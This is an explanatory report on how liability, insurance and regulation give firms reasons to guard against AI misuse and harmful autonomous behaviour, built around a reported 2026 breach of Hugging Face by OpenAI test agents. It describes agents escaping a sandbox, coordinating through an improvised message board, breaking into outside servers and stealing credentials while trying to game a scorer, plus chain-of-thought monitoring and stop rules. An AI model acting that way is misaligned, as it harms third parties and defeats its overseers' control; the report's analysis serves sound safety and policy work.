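# Organisational incentives to prepare for AI misuse and harmful autonomous AI behaviour

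## What organisations need to prepare for, and what preparation involves

Organisational incentives to prepare for AI harm are the rewards and penalties that lead a firm to guard against damage from its AI systems. They include the duty to pay compensation, insurance terms, fines, audits, reporting rules and the way a firm pays and promotes its managers. These incentives are needed because a firm that builds or uses AI bears the expense, delay and lost functionality that its precautions cause, while people outside the firm often suffer much of the loss when a precaution is missing. Legislators, regulators, insurers, large customers and boards can each change the firm's incentives, provided they know what conduct they want from it.

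### Misuse and harmful autonomous behaviour

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write to a thousand pensioners posing as their bank. Real cases are often less clear-cut. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on the chatbot, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The shooter intended the harm, and the province faults OpenAI for how it responded to a dangerous user.

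Harmful autonomous behaviour means an AI system causing harm through actions that nobody asked for or approved. The main worry is AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

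Misuse and harmful autonomous behaviour require different precautions. To prevent misuse, a firm screens customers, refuses dangerous requests and monitors accounts for signs that a user is planning harm. None of these measures helps when the system itself causes harm while carrying out a legitimate request from the firm's own research staff. For that risk, the firm has to confine the system, limit what it can access and be able to halt it.

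A victim may be unable to tell misuse from harmful autonomous behaviour, though. When Hugging Face wrote its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, it had established that an AI agent system carried out the intrusion, but not whose system it was. It thought the attacker might have been using a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one with no such rules. OpenAI told the company whose system it was on 20 July. Until then, a legal remedy that depended on which kind of harm had occurred would have been little use to Hugging Face.

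Responsibility for either kind of harm depends first on who did what. The developer trains the model, the deployer uses it in a product or process, and the user gives it instructions. An injured third party is anyone outside these roles who is harmed. When a bank buys a model to answer its customers' questions, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. In July, OpenAI filled all three roles because it trained the models, ran them in its own tests and set the tasks. Hugging Face was the injured third party.

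Other incidents will involve more firms. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Rogue* raises separate questions about the tester, the host and any outsider who left passwords or weak systems exposed. Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. An outside evaluation partner had misconfigured the test environment, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

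### The breach of Hugging Face

Much of the public record comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report released with it on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' conduct from outside the company. The three carried out the investigation for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, a similar group.

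OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

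Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and by 8 July some had reached the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 agents that later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

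In explaining the motive, OpenAI gives most weight to agents looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they could already produce the answers and expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. On either account, a hard test and a persistent system were enough to cause a serious attack on a third party, with no hostile person involved.

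Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens. Its disclosure gives no cost for this work. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. In a later statement, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it said the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service, which OpenAI does not name. None of these companies or customers had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI was also a victim, because the agents read 956 of its own stored secrets, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs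 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

The warnings had started weeks earlier, in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to agents using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service after an outage on 4 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The people leading the response to the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though colleagues had seen it twice.

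OpenAI had other precautions that it did not use on these tests. One was chain-of-thought monitoring, software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble, which OpenAI used on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate what its July monitors would have caught, because the company has since expanded the system and used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour. OpenAI also reports from preliminary experiments that the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products can cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, OpenAI already had one of the most effective precautions missing from these tests.

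OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test systems and restricted their internet access. It now requires reasoning monitors when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement-learning training or in evaluations. It is writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and it paused some training while it made changes. The outside inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not assess these changes. The team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and its remit excluded the earlier training incidents, the company's own investigation and the company's planned fixes.

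### The procedures, their costs and who gains

Liability, insurance and regulation should lead a firm to adopt the procedures below, listed roughly in the order it would use them. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face says how much they cost, so the table lists types of cost rather than amounts.

| Procedure | Purpose | Cost to the firm | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Learn what a system can and will do before outsiders face it | Staff, computing power, a later launch | Users and third parties; the firm, which avoids selling a faulty product |
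| Limits on access and permissions | Keep one fault or one bad user from doing wide damage | Slower work, tasks the system can no longer do, refusals that annoy honest customers | Third parties; the firm's own systems |
| Monitoring | Notice harmful conduct while there is time to act | Computing power for every run, staff on call, false alarms | Third parties; the firm, if the harm would have reached it |
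| Authority to stop a system | Turn a warning into a halt | Lost runs and missed deadlines, some of them for nothing | Mostly third parties |
| Incident response | Contain the harm, find the cause, repair the damage | Weeks of specialist time, outside lawyers and investigators | The firm and the injured party |
| Notice to those harmed | Let them protect themselves and their customers | Little money; exposure to claims and bad publicity | Almost wholly the injured party |

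A rule on testing needs careful wording, because a duty to test "before release" would never have applied to the research model behind most of the July damage, which had no release date. OpenAI now plans to evaluate models for such harmful behaviour throughout their development, including models it uses only internally. The tests themselves need precautions too, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both did their damage while being tested.

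SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends access controls that predate AI agents: giving each account only the permissions its work requires, using credentials that expire quickly and isolating whatever executes code. These restrictions make agents less useful. OpenAI had connected its sandbox to the shared service because some tasks needed extra software, and that connection became the route out of the sandbox. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder legitimate users. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, so the company had to run an openly available model on its own machines.

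A firm cannot disconnect an agent from the internet if its job requires access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave its test agents internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 sessions, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The worst of these was an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project that real people use.

Monitoring depends on how much it covers. OpenAI says it is using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, a running cost that grows with each system monitored. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted detection caught the July intrusion after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

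An alarm does little good if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes halt valuable work over a false alarm. California alleges that on 20 September the company detected an escaped agent within minutes but the run continued for another two hours, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. No court has tested the claim, but it suggests that insurers and auditors should ask for a log of the runs that staff halted and how long each halt took.

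A few figures show how much time and money incident response can take. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. The six-day inquiry by Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and covered only part of the incident. METR thinks a full investigation of such an event could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A large developer can handle an investigation on that scale, but a small firm that only deploys someone else's model may not be able to.

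Notifying victims takes fewer resources than the other preparations and benefits the firm less. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, the day OpenAI found them, but Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion itself. Victims with weaker defences depend on being notified. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of the intrusion only from Anthropic.

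### Terms from economics and law

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the firm that causes it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when a bar plays loud music until three in the morning. Hugging Face's clean-up was an externality of OpenAI's testing, at least to the extent that OpenAI has not paid for it. Delangue said on 31 July that his company, Hugging Face, would not take legal action for the time being, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

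Liability law can make whoever caused such a cost pay for it. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all morning is liable to the customer who slips on it, while one who mopped it up at once probably is not. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists what a claimant generally has to show: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

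Under strict liability, a firm is liable for harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it injures a person, however strong the cage was. Weil argues for a rule of this sort for frontier AI companies in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*

Product liability makes a maker or seller legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product, such as a toaster whose bad wiring starts a fire. To sue an AI firm on this basis, a claimant must first persuade the court that the AI system counts as a product.

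Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss. For example, a firm has less reason to keep staff on call at the weekend if its insurer pays for every breach and never changes the premium.

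## Work out why a firm does too little

Getting a firm to prepare better requires knowing why it does too little, because a remedy for one cause can fail against another. For example, raising damages adds no incentive for a firm that already could not pay the smaller amount. A rule about who pays for a disaster may not influence managers who have never seriously considered that one could happen.

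### How prepared firms are

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 managers at director level or above in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It found that 21% of deployers claimed to have a mature way of governing AI agents, while 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. Only 30% thought themselves highly prepared on risk and governance, though that was more than the year before.

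Deloitte sells advice on deploying agents, so it gains from finding a gap. But its choice of sample probably makes the gap look smaller. The respondents were all involved in their companies' AI projects, and Deloitte's web page for the survey series, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, describes their organisations as "on the leading edge of AI". Firms that adopted AI later may well be less prepared.

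Insurers are more optimistic. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Underwriters decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. The paper's lead author works for an AI insurance startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several co-authors work for insurers.

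The Lloyd's figure probably comes from a mid-2025 poll, which the Lloyd's Market Association, the market's trade body, describes in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). The poll drew 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Respondents who insure against cyber losses thought an AI malfunction could plausibly bring down a client's computers, but they expected a smaller impact because they had confidence in their clients' risk management.

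Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between the two figures, but the figures are less comparable than they look. Deloitte asked specifically about agents, and a firm that has not yet deployed any can manage its AI risk adequately without a mature model for governing them. The two groups of firms also differ, and slightly more than half of the underwriters did not say they were satisfied.

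Answers also depend heavily on the wording. A later survey of how Lloyd's firms use AI themselves found that 93% of respondents had a governance framework or were building one (Lloyd's Market Association, *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months*, 2026). The survey had 39 responses, from firms with over 60% of the market's capacity. A firm that is still building a framework may have very little in place. An insurer or large customer would learn more by asking when staff last practised shutting down an agent and how long it took them.

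The evidence on developers is patchier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that firms neglect catastrophic risks in particular.

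That inference relies on researchers' opinions about priorities, which are a poor measure of what firms do. The breach of Hugging Face is stronger evidence because OpenAI was not using its reasoning monitors on the tests that went wrong.

### The $150m precaution

An invented example shows how a firm can turn down a precaution that is plainly worth having. A developer with $20bn can spend $150m a year on better confinement and monitoring of its systems. This would cut the yearly chance of an accident that causes $100bn of harm to outsiders from 1% to 0.5%.

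On average, the precaution prevents $500m of harm a year (0.5% of $100bn). After the $150m cost, society is $350m better off.

Now suppose the law makes the firm pay for whatever harm it causes. The firm still cannot pay more than the $20bn it has. Without the precaution, it expects to lose 1% of $20bn, or $200m a year. The precaution would cut that to $100m. The firm would be spending $150m to save $100m, so it does not buy the precaution.

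The firm would break even on the precaution if it had $30bn, because 0.5% of $30bn is $150m. Below that level, higher damages make no difference. If a court could award $200bn instead of $100bn, the firm would still lose only $20bn. Other parts of the calculation can also go wrong, so even a firm with ample money may turn down the precaution.

### Harm the firm does not pay for

The simplest reason is an externality. If no court will make the firm pay, perhaps because the victims cannot show whose system harmed them, the precaution saves it nothing and is not worth buying even for $1m. Partial liability gives the firm only part of the incentive it should have. A firm rich enough to pay the full $100bn would save $500m a year if victims always won their cases, but only $125m if they won one case in four, which is again too little to justify the precaution.

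A board can detect this cause by reading the firm's risk assessment. If the assessment lists downtime, stolen code and lost customers but gives no figure for what outsiders would lose, the firm is counting only its own losses.

The firm in the example is also judgment-proof, since it cannot pay $80bn of the $100bn it would owe. This slightly reduces the real cost of precautions, because a bankrupt firm would have lost the money it spent on them to its victims anyway, a point Trout takes from work by the economists Beard and Shavell. In the example, the discount is 0.5% of $150m, or $750,000 a year, which does not change the firm's decision. The discount matters less when accidents are rarer.

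Studies of environmental damage have found strong signs of the effect in practice. Trout cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) on large, long-term hazards and Boomhower (2019) on drilling. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance can help.

It is less certain how far an inability to pay for harm explains the conduct of leading AI developers. Trout asked which of them could absorb a sudden bill of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might, if their investors did not lose confidence. Trout concluded that other causes matter more, a surprising result that went against earlier arguments by Trout and Weil.

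The company figures in that test are from 2025 and are already well out of date. The test used a figure of about $2bn for Anthropic's annualised revenue, while a Yahoo Finance report of June 2026, which Trout and colleagues cite, put it at $47bn. Growth like this strengthens the finding for the largest startups, although revenue doesn't measure the money available to pay claims.

Whether a firm can pay for a disaster depends on the size of the loss. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses the examples of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16tn. Only the largest developers could hope to pay for a loss the size of Katrina's, and none could pay for one the size of the pandemic's. Anyone judging a proposal should therefore specify the size of the loss before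 deciding whether a firm can pay for it.

The check is to compare the worst credible claim with the firm's insurance and the assets that would survive the accident. Much of a startup's worth lies in its staff and know-how, and staff can leave. In California, where many of them work, a contract cannot stop them from joining a competitor. A firm that runs its riskiest work through a subsidiary with little money deserves particular suspicion.

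### Races and research that rivals can copy

A developer that pauses to test more carefully may lose customers and investors to one that does not. Friedman likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He quotes Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he decided that it would happen with or without him, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". This one executive's account of changing his mind illustrates the reasoning, but it does not prove that the race made his products less safe.

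Suppose the precaution in the example also delays a launch, and the developer loses $400m of profit to a rival in the meantime. The precaution now costs the developer $550m and saves it $500m, so even a firm able to pay for all $100bn of harm would turn it down. The costs and benefits to society have hardly changed, because the rival's owners gain the $400m that the developer loses.

Startups also worry about running out of money. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of an accident or poor sales. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than society needs, while one that mainly fears poor sales takes less care than its limited wealth alone would predict. In studies of airlines and workplace injuries, firms with thin margins had worse safety records, which fits this account. Many AI startups were running at heavy losses when Trout wrote,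 and falling behind a competitor probably seemed a more immediate danger than a rare disaster.

Whether competition reduces care depends on the industry and the kind of fault. One study that Trout cites found more investment in pollution control where a few firms dominated the market, but a later study contradicted it. Among AI firms, competition pushes developers to fix faults that users notice, such as chatbots inventing facts. Developers do less to prevent rare disasters because that work wins few customers in the short term.

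An auditor can tell that a firm is racing its rivals by comparing the original test plan with the testing staff actually did. If work runs late and the firm shortens the tests but keeps the launch date, it is letting competition determine how careful it is.

When a precaution has yet to be invented, the firm that pays for the research may get little of the benefit. Friedman points out that many firms can use the same safety tool at once, and that rivals can copy or reverse-engineer it after release. Suppose a research programme costs $1bn a year and would cut the risk by half a percentage point at each of five similar firms. Society gains $2.5bn a year, but the firm that funds the programme saves at most $500m, and only $100m if it has just $20bn. Each firm would therefore be glad if another funded the programme, but none will start it alone.

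Firms spend heavily on some safety research. For example, they have refined the training of models on people's ratings of their answers because it improves the product. Trout expects them to neglect more exploratory work, such as research on how to build systems that are safe by design, where the firm pays up front and much of any benefit goes to others. A legislator can look for research problems that every developer calls important but none funds.

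### Rescue, rare events and short horizons

Governments find it hard to withhold help after a disaster, and a firm that expects help has less to fear from one. Economists call this charity hazard. Even without saving the firm from bankruptcy, the state might send emergency teams, compensate victims itself or steer contracts towards a firm it regards as vital. In the example, a firm with $100bn that expects the government to cover 80% of the harm saves only $100m from the precaution, the same as the firm with $20bn.

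The evidence that firms do too little because they expect a government rescue is mixed. The best-known case is the banks that were too big to fail in the 2008 financial crisis. The American government shares insurers' losses from terrorism without pricing the risk, and Trout cites evidence that insurers there take less care than those in comparable foreign schemes. But after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, a brief look at the record suggested that the companies received little charity, although they did rely on public emergency services. A disaster could also turn a government against the AI industry, in which case developers could not count on a rescue.

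A regulator can look for signs that a firm expects a bailout by reading its emergency plan to see who would contain the damage. If the plan relies on public agencies and the firm has set aside no money to repay them, the firm has passed part of the cost to taxpayers. Another warning sign would be officials already describing the firm as essential to national security or the economy.

Managers may also misjudge the risk. People tend either to treat a very small chance as zero or to give it far too much weight. Optimists may know the average risk and still believe that their own is lower. People also find it easier to imagine an event they have seen before. Most of this research concerns consumers, but Trout also cites studies that found the same tendencies in managers. Older firms do somewhat better, at least in industries that have already had a disaster.

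A firm that underestimates the risk can still do too little, even if it is wealthy and the law is strict. For example, suppose a firm could pay the full $100bn cost of an accident, but its managers believe the risk is a tenth of its true size. They think the precaution would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, which makes it worth $50m to them, so they won't spend the $150m it costs. They would buy it only if they believed the risk was at least three-tenths of its true size.

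The danger grows with the number of firms, even if all of them mean well. Trout borrows the idea of the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take a harmful step alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to take it. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40%.

A customer or insurer can ask the firm for its written estimate of the chance of a serious accident in the coming year, with the reasoning behind it. If the firm says the risk is negligible but can't produce a calculation, its managers have probably rounded the risk down to zero. OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the alarm of 27 June may have come from this kind of optimism or from a misunderstanding.

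Even managers who judge the risk correctly may not expect to still be in their posts when an accident happens. Trout quotes John Downer, who has written on catastrophic technologies, on the mismatch between rare accidents and managers who stay for only a few years, under pressure from quarterly results. A manager who skips the $150m-a-year precaution for three years saves the firm $450m and has a 97% chance of leaving before any accident. Pay and promotion rules determine how much the manager personally stands to lose from the remaining 3% risk.

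Managers are sometimes right to resist safety spending, because some precautions cost more than they are worth. A better sign that they are focused on the short term is that they accept a precaution in principle but postpone it in every budget. Boards can also check whether any of the people who approved the delay still work at the firm.

### Whether customers, reputation and investors are enough

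AI firms already have a great deal to lose if their products are unsafe, which is a fair argument against new rules. Customers pay less for a product that might hurt them, and they leave after it does. Polinsky and Shavell, whose work Trout summarises, argue that this pressure can partly or wholly replace liability for unsafe products. Some studies have found that extra liability did little to make products safer. Where customers can easily switch between similar products, firms may compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it.

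The behaviour of AI customers largely fits this argument. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. A developer that can show its agents are reliable stands to win that business. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, which they would not do without some confidence in their products.

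Reputation can also lead firms to watch one another. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives operators report cards. Trout considers it an unusually effective example of an industry policing itself.

Investors may have the strongest reason to insist on care. In March 2025 they valued OpenAI at $300bn, which Trout estimates was about 75 times its most recent annual revenue, so most of the value lay in profits it had yet to earn. A ruinous accident would destroy those future profits as well as the firm's present assets. In the example, the owners of the firm with $20bn in assets would pay for the precaution if they also expected more than $10bn of future profit, because they would then stand to lose more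 than $30bn.

These are good arguments where customers are concerned. Trout separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt strangers, and finds that markets do much less to protect strangers. If a coding agent crashes the main computer system of the company that bought it, that company can demand its money back, warn others and change supplier. A stranger harmed by the agent can't ask for a refund or take their business elsewhere, because they never bought it.

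One example in that 2025 paper is a model that escapes during pre-release testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents came close to doing this at Hugging Face. Losing any business it had from Hugging Face would have been a trivial penalty for OpenAI.

A firm can still lose customers when its product harms strangers, but only if someone traces the harm to that firm and buyers hear about it and take it as a warning, even though the fault never affected them. Business customers already struggle to judge how a complex AI system will behave when they use it themselves. In cases of misuse, demand can even favour weaker safeguards, because a customer who wants to commit fraud prefers a model that refuses fewer requests.

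The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. The operators already carried liability insurance, yet they organised themselves only after the accident, and they had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke a plant's licence. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to that regulator. AI developers also share a reputation, so each is tempted to save money on safety and benefit from the others' good name.

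Investors protect the company's future only against events that would end it. If victims cannot sue and customers do not leave, a disaster that harms strangers may cost the owners very little. Racing competitors can also cancel the incentive to take precautions. If the precaution raised the chance of commercial failure by half a percentage point, and that failure cost the owners as much as the accident would, they would gain nothing from the precaution, however large their future profits.

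Share prices could in principle help show whether investors punish a developer for harming strangers. If they do, the developer's market value should fall after such an accident by more than the firm expects to spend on damages and repairs. But OpenAI is private and has no daily share price, and a fall at Alphabet or Microsoft would be hard to interpret because both sell so much besides AI.

Market discipline is therefore a fair reason to leave frequent, visible product faults to customers and ordinary contracts. Trout reaches much the same view, despite working for a company that sells insurance against such faults. The case for relying on the market is poor for rare disasters that harm third parties, and new rules have the most to add there.

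### Matching the remedy to the cause

Several causes can act on one firm, and removing one may leave its decision unchanged. If the developer in the example found a way to pay the full $100bn, its saving would rise from $100m to $500m, but a $400m loss from a delayed launch would still deter it. A proposal should therefore name the causes it leaves in place as well as those it removes.

| Cause | Kind of remedy that addresses it | A remedy likely to miss it |
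|---|---|---|
| Externality | Liability to outsiders, or a charge on the risk itself | Better product information for customers |
| Being judgment-proof | Compulsory insurance or proof of funds; duties that apply before harm occurs | Higher damages |
| Racing for market share | Minimum standards that bind all rivals at once | A pledge by one firm to go slower |
| Safety research that rivals can copy | Public grants or research that firms fund jointly | Making each firm liable for its own accidents only |
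| Expected bailouts | Charging in advance for public backing; a duty to repay emergency costs | A promise of no rescue that nobody believes |
| Neglect of rare events | Outside estimates of risk, disaster exercises and reports of near misses | Damages for an event that managers do not expect |
| Managers' short horizons | Pay and penalties that follow managers after they leave; costs that arrive every year, such as insurance premiums | A fine on the company many years later |

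## Choose the liability rule

Making a firm pay for harm to outsiders removes the simplest reason for preparing too little. A legislator still has to choose what a victim must prove, and that choice affects which precautions the firm takes. The main options are negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and criminal liability. Victims sue for damages under all of these except criminal liability, where the state prosecutes.

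The breach of Hugging Face shows how each rule applies to harmful autonomous behaviour. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical case of misuse. A company releases a powerful model without checking carefully how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Reasonable safeguards in the model would have stopped the criminal.

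### Negligence

Negligence law already applies to AI firms in the United States. A company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have no contract with it. Courts treat breaking a safety statute or ignoring normal industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain.

The weakness of a negligence rule is that negligence is hard to prove. Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the claimant must name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system does not count. Victims also can't see a developer's choices about design, training and safety, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) gives as a reason not to rely on negligence at all.

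Hugging Face would have an easier time than most claimants because OpenAI has publicly reported leaving its reasoning monitors off during these tests and letting the tests continue after an alarm. The type of loss might be a bigger problem, since American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial harm, and much of what the breach cost Hugging Face was probably staff time and outside specialists. Its lawyers would have to persuade a court that compromised servers count as damaged property.

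The worm's victims face more obstacles. They may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone whose model it was. If they do find out, the developer can argue that the criminal's act broke the causal link between its carelessness and their loss. That argument usually fails if the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have publicly warned about such misuse for years. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, so the outcome may differ from state to state.

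Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. Nobody needs to inspect the car's software to see that something went wrong. The inference is weaker for the worm, because a determined criminal can get past even careful safeguards on a model.

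Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has rightly barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar defence when a passenger sued over false information its chatbot had given him about bereavement fares. The airline argued, without success, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Under the Californian law, the claimant must still prove causation and foreseeability, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. OpenAI therefore couldn't argue in a Californian court that its agents acted alone, but it could still argue that it had no reason to expect the attack. The warnings its staff saw in May and June would make that argument hard to win.

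*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. How much such a bill would help a victim depends on which obstacle it lowers. Hugging Face would benefit less from a right to see the developer's records than from a rule allowing claims for financial losses. The worm's victims most need help with tracing the worm and showing that the harm was foreseeable.

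Under a negligence rule, a firm may avoid investigating or writing down its risks because the record could later help a claimant. Legislators should plan for this. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring firms to investigate and document risks, or treating this work as evidence of care. A regulator may spot the problem when a firm's written risk assessments get shorter and vaguer after its lawyers start reviewing them.

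### Product liability

Product liability depends, at least in principle, on the product rather than the firm's conduct. The claimant must show that the AI system is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A defect may lie in the design or in a failure to warn about a danger.

This is only partly a form of strict liability, though people often call it that. Since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has treated a design as defective when its risks outweigh its benefits, a test that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes as closer to negligence. The claimant usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. The worm's victims would therefore argue that the developer could have trained the model to refuse such requests without making it much less useful to honest programmers.

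Whether AI counts as a product is less settled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a later case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court allowed a product claim to proceed over the death of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Settlements compensate families but leave later claimants with little new law to rely on.

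Other claimants plead several theories at once. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which also concerns a teenager's suicide, allege defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. *St. Clair v. X.AI* is a purer case of misuse. A woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images at users' request. She has sued only the chatbot's maker, not the users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). If her product claims succeed, victims of misuse won't always have to find the user to win compensation.

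Hugging Face would probably gain little from ordinary product liability, because the research model that did most of the damage was never on sale. A rule that covers products firms sell may not cover what they do in their own laboratories.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, might close that gap. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer to include someone who designs a system for their own commercial use, so the bill could cover an internal research model. Claimants could sue for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. For a design claim, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible,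 though they could use circumstantial evidence if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect.

State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, which matters when each victim has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law. Retroactive liability compensates past victims, but it can't change the precautions firms took before the law passed, and it invites a constitutional challenge. A legislator who cares mainly about incentives could drop this provision and lose little.

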